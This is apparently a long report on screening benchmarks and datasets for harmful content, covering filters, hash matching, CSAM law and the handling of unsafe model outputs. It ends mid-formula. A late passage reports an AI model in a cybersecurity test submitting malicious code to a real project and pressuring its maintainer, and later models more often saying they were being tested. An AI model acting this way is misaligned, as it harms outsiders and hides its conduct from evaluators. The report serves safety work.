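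Even a benchmark with few items can take a long time to review if the items are long. Reading 500 court judgments of 20,000 words each, at 250 words a minute, takes about 667 hours. Programming benchmarks have the same problem when the question is a short bug report but the item includes an entire code repository. Reviewers who read every question but not the accompanying documents or code have not screened the benchmark.

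People can look at a picture quickly and miss much of what it shows. A reviewer can recognise a naked body in one second but may need longer to read a slogan on a distant banner or a name on an envelope. At ten seconds per picture, reviewing CIFAR-10 would take 167 hours, even though its pictures are far too small to show a readable name on an envelope. Large photographs need more time each, and videos need even more.

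Software can generate test items faster than anyone can read them. A developer who reviews 5,000 items, improves the instructions to the model and generates the set again has 5,000 new items to read. Some benchmarks generate new questions for every test, to stop models from memorising the answers, so there is no final set to read. Reviewers can read the templates and word lists that the software combines, but a template about who stole a wallet and a list of nationalities are each harmless until they combine into a question that links a nationality with theft. To find the bad combinations, reviewers have to read samples of the finished questions. Even if a sample of 300 contains no bad questions, one in 100 of all the questions generated could still be bad.

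## Using software to choose what people read

One person reading a million items at 30 seconds each would need about 8,300 hours, or four working years. The makers of a collection that size can instead run software over all of it and have people read only the items it flags. The tools for this triage are word lists, trained classifiers, hash matching, and general-purpose AI models that follow a written policy.

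### What each tool can detect

A word list flags every item that contains a word on it. It takes very little computing to run, and anyone can check why it flagged an item, but it ignores meaning. A list of swear words would miss the worksheet problem about slaves picking oranges, and adding "slave" to the list would flag every history question about the slave trade. In a mathematics benchmark, the neo-Nazi code 1488 may simply be the answer to 31 × 48.

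The results also depend on how the software matches words. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested word lists for finding image captions that mention children. Software that searched for strings of letters found "brat" inside "celebration". Searching for whole words avoided this mistake, but it can miss misspellings that aren't on the list. The longest list had 556 entries, including emojis and common typing errors.

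As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers train a classifier on thousands of items that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and it learns to tell the two apart without being given the policy behind the labels. Developers who change the policy have to train it again. Most classifiers give each item a score, and the benchmark maker chooses the score at which an item is flagged. A classifier can catch an insult that contains no listed word, but it can also reproduce its labellers' prejudices. If they tended to find ordinary African American English toxic, as some raters in Sap and colleagues' 2022 study did, the classifier will too.

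In 2022, Patrick Schramowski, Christopher Tauchmann and Kristian Kersting built a picture classifier called Q16, named after the datasheet question about offensive content, which they numbered 16. They started from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and tuned it on photographs that people had rated as morally good or bad. They then ran Q16 on ImageNet and on OpenImages, another large collection of labelled photographs, and summarised the flagged pictures with automatic captions and word clouds. A dataset's makers could use such a summary to answer the datasheet question without looking at every picture. However, the summary covers only what Q16 flags, and nobody can say how much it misses in ImageNet because the whole collection has never been labelled for offensive content.

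Hash matching looks for copies of known illegal images. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes from abuse images they have confirmed. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays much the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. Both let the benchmark's makers check their files without looking at them, and a match is strong evidence that a file is a known illegal image. Neither finds images that no organisation has recorded, and a classifier is the only automatic option for those. OpenAI (2026) published documentation for one such classifier in November, including a section on its known limitations.

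Models that follow a written policy are the newest of these tools. The benchmark maker describes in ordinary language what to flag, and the model reads that description with each item. LlavaGuard, which Lukas Helff, Felix Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for pictures. Its standard policy has nine categories, and the model returns a verdict, a category and a reason. A maker who wants to keep medical nudity can edit the policy instead of training a new classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does the same for text. Such models can also read a question and the answer marked correct, so in principle they can detect an item that gives credit for a prejudiced answer. They are slower and more expensive than classifiers, and sometimes they answer an item instead of labelling it.

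### How much people still have to read

Suppose that 1,000 of a million items are harmful, and that a filter has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable items. It flags 900 harmful items and 19,980 acceptable ones, so people read 20,880 items, which takes 174 hours at 30 seconds each. Only 4.3% of those items are harmful, because there are 999 acceptable items for every harmful one in the full set, so even a small error rate produces many false positives.

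Nobody reads the remaining 100 harmful items, because the filter doesn't flag them. Readers will also miss some of the 900 it does flag. If they catch 80% of those, they find 720 of the original 1,000, so the recall of the whole process is 72%. Triage may make harmful items a little easier to spot, though, because they make up 4.3% of what people read instead of 0.1%, which should weaken the tendency to overlook rare things.

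To find out what the filter missed, the makers could read some of the 979,120 items it didn't flag. About one in 9,800 of these is harmful, so if they read 10,000 at random, they would spend 83 hours and find about one. More than a third of the time, they would find none. Even then, by the rule of three, the unflagged items could still include nearly 300 harmful ones, which would make the filter's recall about 75% instead of 90%.

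Reviewers can check what a filter misses by sampling items that scored just below its threshold, where many of the misses probably are, or by planting known harmful items in the file and counting how many it flags. Both methods work best for kinds of harm that somebody has anticipated. If neither the filter nor the reviewers recognize a coded reference, items that contain it may score close to zero, well below the sampled range, and nobody will think to plant one.

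Moving the threshold trades reading time against missed items. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two show what a stricter and a looser setting might do:

| Recall | Acceptable items wrongly flagged | Items people read | Share of those that are harmful | Harmful items nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2% | 2,698 | 25.9% | 300 |
| 90% | 2% | 20,880 | 4.3% | 100 |
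| 97% | 10% | 100,870 | 1.0% | 30 |

Adding a second tool has a similar effect. Creţu and colleagues looked for pictures of children in a sample of about 10,000 pictures of people. A vision model given only the pictures found 87.9% of those showing children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. They then gave the model the captions as well, and also flagged any picture whose caption matched their longest word list. This raised the share found to 93.9% and the share wrongly flagged to 35.0%. In that sample, each additional picture of a child found came with about 20 more false alarms.

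Triage is a poor choice for a benchmark of 5,000 items, because one person can read the whole set in 42 hours. Software is more useful there as an additional check. Suppose people read every item and catch 80% of the harmful ones, and a filter with 90% recall also checks every item. If their errors are independent, and a second look confirms each correct flag, together they catch 98% of the harmful items. With triage, where people read only the items the filter flags, they catch only 72%.

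### How accurate the software is

*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and a model labelled the same 19,422 YouTube videos. The experts were ten communication and digital media students with extensive training in the task. Three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each video. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, received each video's thumbnail, 14 still frames, title, description and transcript. It labelled each video three times, and the study used the majority label. The experts labelled 77.8% of the videos harmful, the crowdworkers 65.2% and the model 54.0%.

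Jo and Wojcieszak treated the experts' labels as correct and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.70 and the crowdworkers 0.52. Because every final label was yes or no, these scores and the totals allow a rough estimate of the error rates. The model caught about 64% of the videos that the experts considered harmful and wrongly flagged about 24% of the rest. The crowdworkers caught more of the harmful videos, about 75%, but mainly because they labeled most videos harmful, including about 71% of the harmless ones.

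The three crowdworkers also disagreed a lot with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.21, compared with 0.78 for the model's three verdicts. The model's verdicts were consistent but not necessarily accurate. It can make the same mistake three times, so running it again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer.

These numbers are only a rough guide for a benchmark maker. The videos came from searches and channels chosen for harmful content, so harm was common, and the definition of harm was broad enough to include clickbait titles and video-game footage. A single expert usually set the standard. GPT-4-Turbo dates from November 2023, and later models do better on some tasks.

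OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the later models, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version had an F1 score of 82.9% on a public set of moderation examples and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of questions that users put to a chatbot. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is high only if both are.) On a harder internal test that required the right label under several policies at once, the larger version was correct for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

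OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. For topics such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content and a slower reasoning model to judge it. A benchmark maker could do the same and have people read what the reasoning model flags. But each stage misses some harmful items. If both filters have 90% recall and their errors are independent, only 81% of the harmful items reach the readers.

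Performance also varies with the material. *SafePro* (2026) tested screening models on unsafe tasks that someone might give an AI agent in a professional job. gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them on average, ranging from 30.3% in government work to 83.3% in the information sector. Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. Harmful requests written in ordinary office language seem hard for such models to detect.

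In *SafePro*, general-purpose models recognised many more unsafe tasks when they were asked to judge the tasks and given definitions of the unsafe categories than when they were following instructions. Gemini 3 Flash went from 32.7% to 91.3%, and GPT-5-mini from 44.4% to 88.4%. The two settings differed in more than the definitions, so it isn't clear how much the definitions helped. Still, a benchmark maker who asks a model for a verdict should include definitions, since they take only a few lines of text.

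Longer policies cause new errors. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 chatbot conversations and policies averaging 16 to 33 rules, and asked which rules each conversation broke. When the rules were independent, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 58.1%. When some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, the figures fell to 35.3% and 30.4%. Both models scored below 14% when the policies were rewritten in invented terminology, but few benchmark makers would write such a policy.

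The 54.0% sounds worse than it is, because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time would get all 16 right only about 52% of the time. A screener usually needs to know only whether an item breaks any rule, which is easier. Some of the apparent errors may also be faults in the labels, which came from votes among other AI models, though experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

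Benchmark makers can learn more from the kinds of error than from the scores. Models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking, so they sometimes treated a view that the chatbot quoted or denied as one it endorsed. A screening model that did this would flag a history question for quoting a racist speech. Models also applied exceptions too readily because of a single phrase. Splitting up the task helped the smaller models. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard found exactly the right set in only 2.0% of cases when it read a whole policy with exceptions, but in 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already selected. A benchmark maker who uses such a model should ask several short questions about each item instead of pasting in a ten-page code of conduct.

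### What a word list removed from C4

The best evidence on wrongful removal comes from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages for training language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a list first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this step and examined what the list had removed.

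C4 has 365 million pages, and the version made without the word list has 395 million. The list therefore removed about 8% of the pages, but these held about 21% of the text because they were on average more than three times as long as the pages it kept. A single listed word was enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. The same would happen in a benchmark of court judgments or repositories, where one quoted obscenity could remove an item of 20,000 words.

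Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore ones the list's makers wanted to remove, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

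The differences between dialects were larger. Software estimated which variety of English each page was written in, and the researchers compared how often the list removed each one:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The estimates came from a model trained on tweets and census data, so they may be wrong for many individual pages. But they would have to be badly wrong to account for a gap this wide. One cause of the gap is that a word list flags words regardless of who is speaking to whom.

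Suppose a benchmark starts with 9,000 forum posts in White-aligned English and 1,000 in African American English, and a word list removes posts at the rates found in C4. That leaves 8,442 and 580, so the share in African American English falls from 10% to 6.4%. If a model answers 90% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second, its overall score rises only from 88.0% to 88.7%. Hardly anyone would notice that change, even though the benchmark has lost 42% of its posts in African American English, the group on which the model does worse.

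The remaining 580 posts are also unrepresentative. They contain no reclaimed slurs and less about sex and relationships, so the benchmark can't measure how a model handles those. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists to build datasets from the web, which is good advice when deletion is automatic. Using a list only to flag items for a reader does much less damage, because the reader can keep a flagged post about a wedding. The makers should also count flags and removals by dialect or topic, where they can, and look into any group that loses far more posts than the others.

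### Illegal images that ordinary filters missed

LAION-5B was a collection of more than five billion links to web pictures, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The non-profit LAION had filtered it for illegal content before releasing it. Thiel (2023) found that it still linked to many hundreds of known abuse images, as described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory.

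404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) describes how Thiel took links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for pictures that closely resembled the confirmed ones, because images of the same victims tended to cluster. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that more than 32 million entries were examined. The search found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, the researchers did not view any of the abuse images.

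Like other triage, this search depended on its first filter, so an abuse image that LAION's classifier rated safe would probably never have reached PhotoDNA. Thiel calls the report's count a significant undercount, partly for this reason and partly because the hash databases are incomplete and many links no longer worked.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports comparing the whole collection with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with another list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's study had confirmed.

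The Canadian Centre's list of 14 million image hashes matched 1,129 entries, the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million matched 18, and Thiel's 3,114 matched 1,714. Some entries matched more than one list, but at least 1,089 of the 2,236 that LAION removed matched only Thiel's, so LAION would have missed nearly half of them if it had used only the two organisations' lists. Those lists could find only exact copies, whereas Thiel had also used PhotoDNA and searched for similar pictures, which probably explains much of the difference.

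LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. It is an upper bound only for exact matches to images the organisations already knew about, so it excludes unreported abuse and resized copies that nobody had recorded.

LAION also found that the overwhelming majority of the matched images scored above 0.99 out of 1 on its classifier for unsafe content. The classifier had rated them as very likely unsafe, but it couldn't separate them from a vast amount of legal pornography. For the new version, LAION removed every entry that scored above 0.95 and also had a suspicious caption, which came to about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the collection. These removals also helped to hide the 2,236 illegal links from anyone comparing an old copy with the new one, because millions of other entries are missing too. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough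 and advised other dataset makers to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations.

Screening tools can themselves be trained on abuse images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs the Project Arachnid matching system that had helped confirm Stanford's findings, found such images in NudeNet, a dataset for building nudity detectors. Of the more than 250 academic works the Centre counted, some only cited NudeNet or used a classifier trained on it, so fewer teams had the files on their computers. But some researchers who ran a nudity filter to clean their own data were relying on a tool trained on data that included abuse images.

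LAION-5B and NudeNet were large scraped collections that nobody had reviewed item by item, so they are weak evidence about benchmarks of exam questions, or about any set that people have checked in full. They matter to benchmark makers who take pictures from the open web. These makers should run the hash check before any person looks at the pictures, so that reviewers don't come across illegal images.

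### The 2026 report that filtering fails

In July 2026 pressetext's *Datensatzfilterung taugt nicht gegen CSAM* ("Filtering datasets is no use against CSAM") reported that researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, had found that filtering offers limited protection and is easy to get around. This is almost certainly the study by Creţu, who works at CISPA, and colleagues. They tested whether developers can stop an image generator from producing CSAM by removing every picture of a child, abusive or not, from its training data. They did not examine hash matching or the removal of known abuse images, so the headline is broader than what they tested.

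An image generator can combine concepts from separate training images, so one trained on both pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to produce child sexual abuse images even if its training data contained none. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

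Creating abuse images for an experiment would be illegal, so the researchers used a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses. They tested more than 20 ways of detecting children and chose a combination of vision model and word list that reached 93.9% recall. They then used this combination to filter two collections of captioned pictures, CC3M and LAION-Face. The filter removed 27.2% of the pictures in CC3M, although only about 7% showed children, and missed at least 9,800 pictures of children. It missed about 519,000 in LAION-Face, which is larger.

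The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, and had people judge whether the resulting images showed a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such pictures harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were enough to get one with high probability. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Someone able to modify the model could remove most of the remaining protection by training it on 1,000 pictures of children for 16 minutes on a single graphics processor. Further training could restore the ability to produce such pictures even when the original filtering had been perfect. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or "mother".

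These are good reasons to doubt that filtering alone can make an image generator safe, especially one that anyone can download and modify. They have little bearing on whether benchmark makers should screen their pictures. The makers remove illegal images because possessing them is a crime and every copy continues the harm to the victims, and both reasons hold whatever a generator can do.

The study's main limitation is that it used glasses as a substitute for nudity, and nobody knows how similar the two are in this respect. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of the relevant pictures would be enough. Researchers can't test this directly, because they would break the law if the model produced what they were testing for.

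## Unsafe outputs from provocative prompts in labelling and testing

Reviewers and filters can check a benchmark's questions and stored answers before release, but not the responses that models will give during testing. Any of these responses may be an unsafe output, meaning an answer, image or action that is harmful, offensive or illegal. A provocative prompt is one likely to produce such an output, whether or not its writer intended this. Safety benchmarks such as AILuminate use provocative prompts on purpose, and other benchmarks contain some by accident. Unsafe outputs can also appear before testing, when benchmark makers use a model to label or translate items.

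### Why harmless questions can draw unsafe answers

Suppose a creative-writing benchmark asks models to continue a story that begins "The new family moved in on Sunday, and by Monday the whole street was talking." No reviewer would remove that item, but a model might continue it with the neighbours' insults about the family's religion. Conversely, a model may politely refuse to answer an openly racist question.

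Samuel Gehman and colleagues measured how often inoffensive openings lead to toxic text in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took sentences from web pages and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of the roughly 100,000 prompts scored below 0.5 and so counted as non-toxic. They then had five language models generate 25 continuations of each prompt. GPT-2 generated at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones.

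The 48% is high partly because GPT-2 generated 25 outputs for each prompt. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of toxic text per output would give the same figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. A benchmark maker who tried each prompt once would then see toxic text from about one prompt in 38, and might wrongly conclude that the others were safe.

The models of 2020 continued whatever text they received. Developers have since trained chat models to avoid toxic language, with good results on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the share of toxic continuations as 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4. But later models do much worse when the task is harmless and the input contains harmful text, as is usual when a benchmark maker has a model process items.

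### What happens when a model labels a harmful item

Suppose a benchmark maker asks a model to label forum posts as acceptable, insulting or threatening, and one post threatens a teacher by name. The model may answer "threatening", which is correct and harmless. It may refuse, leaving the post without a label. Or it may write more than the label, such as quoting the threat as its reason or adding details of its own. The maker then has harmful text in a column that should contain only labels, and may publish it without checking.

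In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on similar work. They used a model without safety training to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence, but left out child sexual abuse. They gave each model every text with each of nine innocent instructions, such as to translate it, summarise it, explain it or write a story based on it. Each model therefore gave 12,213 answers, and OpenAI's moderation software judged which were harmful.

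| Model | Share of answers judged harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 | 43.8% |
| Vicuna | 43.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
| Gemma | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.3% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro were among the newest models when the study came out in March 2026, though their makers have since replaced them. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, so benchmark makers can't assume a newer model will handle harmful items more safely.

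Translations were harmful most often, in 51.2% of cases on average and 95.6% for Qwen3. Summaries were harmful in 40.0% of cases and explanations in 35.2%. The rate fell to 7.1% when the models only had to write something new on the text's general topic. A benchmark maker who asks a model for a label and an explanation should therefore expect many explanations to repeat the item's harmful content.

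Most of the harmful material came from the input. Another model rated how much each harmful answer drew on the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Translations averaged 4.94. New writing on the text's topic or in its style averaged only about 3, so the models contributed more themselves in those tasks.

These rates are approximate. When two people labelled a sample of 600 answers, the best moderation tools agreed with them only about 80% of the time. Perspective, which supplied the scores in *RealToxicityPrompts*, agreed less than 73% of the time. The study counts harmful answers but not refusals. Llama 3's low rate may come from refusing, softening the text or misunderstanding the task, and only refusals would leave an obvious gap in a set of labels.

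Chu and colleagues consider it a failing when a model carries on with a task that involves harmful material. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public. Refusal is reasonable if bomb-making instructions have slipped into a set of exam questions. But a Polish version of a hate-speech benchmark needs an accurate translation of every insult, and a model that refuses to translate the insults or softens them spoils the items. The model can't distinguish the two cases unless the benchmark's maker explains what it is for.

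In the study, telling models to check the text for safety before starting greatly reduced harmful answers. For labelling, though, this instruction could easily increase refusals. A simpler precaution is to ask for the label alone and have software reject any answer that isn't on the list of permitted labels. If the makers also need the model's reasons, they can store them in a separate file and treat that file as harmful content.

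### How refusals distort the labels

Refusals cluster in certain categories, so the remaining labels are not representative of the whole collection. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,717 questions in Kazakh, written in the style of children and teenagers, on 11 sensitive subjects. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001, with rates ranging from 5.5% in one category to 53.8% in another.

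Many of the questions deserve an answer, such as what rude speech means or whom the writer can talk to about wanting to hurt themselves. It is therefore doubtful that the low refusal rates are safety gaps, as the researchers concluded. A refusal rate doesn't show whether the answers given were helpful or harmful. The differences in refusal rates between categories are more relevant to labelling. The study tested answers to questions, not labels, but a labelling model that refused just as unevenly would seriously distort a benchmark maker's results.

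Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 forum posts about sport, of which 50 are harmful, and 1,000 about self-harm, of which 300 are harmful. The labelling model refuses to label 5.5% of the sport posts and 53.8% of the self-harm posts. Within each group, it refuses harmful and acceptable posts at the same rate, and it labels the rest correctly.

| Subject | Posts | Harmful posts | Refused | Labelled | Labelled harmful |
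|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1,000 | 50 | 55 | 945 | 47 |
| Self-harm | 1,000 | 300 | 538 | 462 | 139 |
| Total | 2,000 | 350 | 593 | 1,407 | 186 |

The true prevalence is 17.5%, and the model correctly labels every post it doesn't refuse. If the maker drops the refused posts, the apparent prevalence is 13.2%. Some labelling software fills empty fields with a default value, which makes the error larger. The apparent prevalence is then 9.3% if the default is "acceptable" and about 39% if it is "harmful".

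In reality a model is more likely to refuse the harmful posts. If its 538 refusals about self-harm included all 300 harmful posts on that topic, the only harmful posts left would be the 47 about sport, and the apparent prevalence would be 3.3%. A benchmark built from the labelled posts would have no harmful examples about self-harm, so it couldn't test whether a filter recognises such posts.

Benchmark makers can avoid this by recording refusals as a separate outcome, counting them by category and having people label the refused posts. Reading 593 posts at 30 seconds each takes about five hours. Trying a different model first would leave fewer posts for people to label, but two models trained in similar ways may well refuse the same ones.

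### Where the unsafe outputs of a test run end up

Researchers usually test several models at once and collect several answers to each prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If they collect five answers per prompt from each of ten models, 1,000 prompts produce 50,000 outputs. If 4% of those are unsafe, the researchers will have 2,000 unsafe outputs, twice the number of prompts, even if every prompt passed screening.

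The 2,000 unsafe outputs could all come from 40 prompts that lead to an unsafe answer every time. The benchmark's makers could find those prompts in a small trial and decide whether to keep them. But if every answer to every prompt has an independent 4% chance of being unsafe, about 87% of the prompts will lead to at least one unsafe answer in 50, and removing them would remove most of the benchmark. Real tests fall between these extremes. In the study by Chu and colleagues, texts containing graphic violence led to harmful answers in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hateful texts.

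The nine models in that study produced 109,917 answers, and the software classified roughly 30,000 of them as harmful. Probably nobody read most of these, since software did the main labelling and two people checked a sample of 600.

How many unsafe outputs people see depends on how the researchers choose what to read. In the example with 50,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 40 unsafe ones. If software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% picks the outputs instead, it flags 1,800 unsafe outputs and 960 acceptable ones. Reading these takes 23 hours, far less than reading all 50,000, but the material is much more distressing because nearly two thirds of it is unsafe.

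Copies of the answers also accumulate. The company that runs the model may keep them in its logs, and the researchers save them on their own machines. If the researchers use another company's model to grade the answers, that company receives all 50,000 too. More copies end up in backups, spreadsheets shared between colleagues, and examples pasted into draft papers. Deleting the main results file leaves these other copies in place.

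Many researchers publish their test logs so that others can check the scores. This is good scientific practice, but a log that pairs dangerous questions with a model's most detailed answers may be more harmful than the benchmark itself. Developers who collect web pages for training can collect the log too, and a later model may learn from the unsafe answers.

Conversation logs already serve as training data on a large scale. WildChat is a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Wenting Zhao and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2024 that automatic tools rated about 10% of the users' messages and nearly 7% of the chatbots' replies as toxic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the users' side of WildChat to imitate real users. They had it converse with AI assistants,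 trained the assistants on the results and published the simulated conversations. Any toxic language that remained in the original logs could therefore reappear in the simulated ones.

### Filters, restricted logs and isolated environments

Participants in a live study see a model's answers as soon as it writes them, so only an automatic filter can stop an unsafe answer from reaching them. Suh and colleagues compared their assistants in a study with 283 participants. If each participant in a study of that size received 20 answers and 4% were unsafe, there would be about 226 unsafe answers, and a filter with 90% recall would miss about 23. Participants should therefore know what they might see and be able to stop at any time.

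Filtering can also bias the result. If the software silently replaces each blocked answer with a new one, participants see only the less safe model's better answers, and its rating goes up. Researchers should report how many answers the filter blocked for each model alongside the ratings.

Simulated users reduce the number of people exposed to unsafe outputs, because a model takes the participant's place while the assistant is still unreliable. However, they are an imperfect substitute. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a model that was only instructed to play a user. Real participants preferred this assistant to the untrained version just 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a model that imitated WildChat users won 58% of its comparisons. Researchers can thus use simulators for much of the early testing, but they still need people to find out whether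 the assistant has improved.

Researchers can keep unsafe outputs in a separate encrypted folder, name the people who may open it and set a date for deletion. They can publish the scores and each output's identifier, and release the full text only to people who need it. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions in *Evaluation without Generation*, a study on detecting image generators that people had adapted to produce CSAM. Authorised organisations kept the illegal generators throughout. The researchers promised to delete their adult image collections, and the generators they had trained on them, once the paper was published.

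A text filter isn't enough for models that can take actions, because the unsafe output may be an email, a purchase or a change to somebody's software. Testers normally run such a model in a copy of the systems it needs, with no connection to real ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

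The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. An instruction not to harm outsiders is therefore a poor substitute for a closed network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

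### The law on testing for CSAM

Testers usually find out whether a model can produce something harmful by asking for it and looking at the result. But according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, regardless of intent or success. Developers there therefore can't test an image generator's safeguards against this material by prompting for it.

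British law created a similar obstacle. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal in the UK (UK government factsheet, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation warned in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating a criminal image. The UK government concedes in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing, or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

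Parliament addressed this in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether a technology could be used to create it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

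Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but a developer has no defence under it until Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has authorised that developer. The regulations may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, allow the government to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) wrote that the government had widened the power beyond abuse images to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. The last matters for language models because a chatbot can give illegal advice without producing any picture.

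The defence is designed for organisations that deliberately test for illegal material, so it may be of little use to a university team whose image generator accidentally produces an illegal image from ordinary prompts about beaches and birthday parties. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) cites research which found that even unmodified image generators have some potential to produce CSAM unintentionally. Matching the outputs against databases of known abuse images won't help, because the image is new. Teams that test image generators should therefore run a classifier on the outputs before anyone looks at them, and get legal advice beforehand on what to do with any image it flags.

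### Assessing an image generator without making images

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a way to recognise, without producing any images, generators that people have adapted to make CSAM. Offenders often adapt them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that needs little compute, leaves the original model unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adaptor. Platforms that host adaptors need to know which ones are illegal, and they can't rely on the uploader's description.

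An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The researchers' method, called Gaussian probing, uses the same process but never finishes the picture. It works as follows:

1. The tester adds the adaptor to the original model and gives it random noise, with no prompt.
2. Software records the numbers inside selected layers of the model at each step.
3. It averages these numbers over all the steps, and then over many different samples of noise.
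4. A classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is known, uses the averages to decide which kind the new adaptor most resembles.

If H(t, j) stands for the internal numbers at step t for noise sample j, the average over T steps and m samples is

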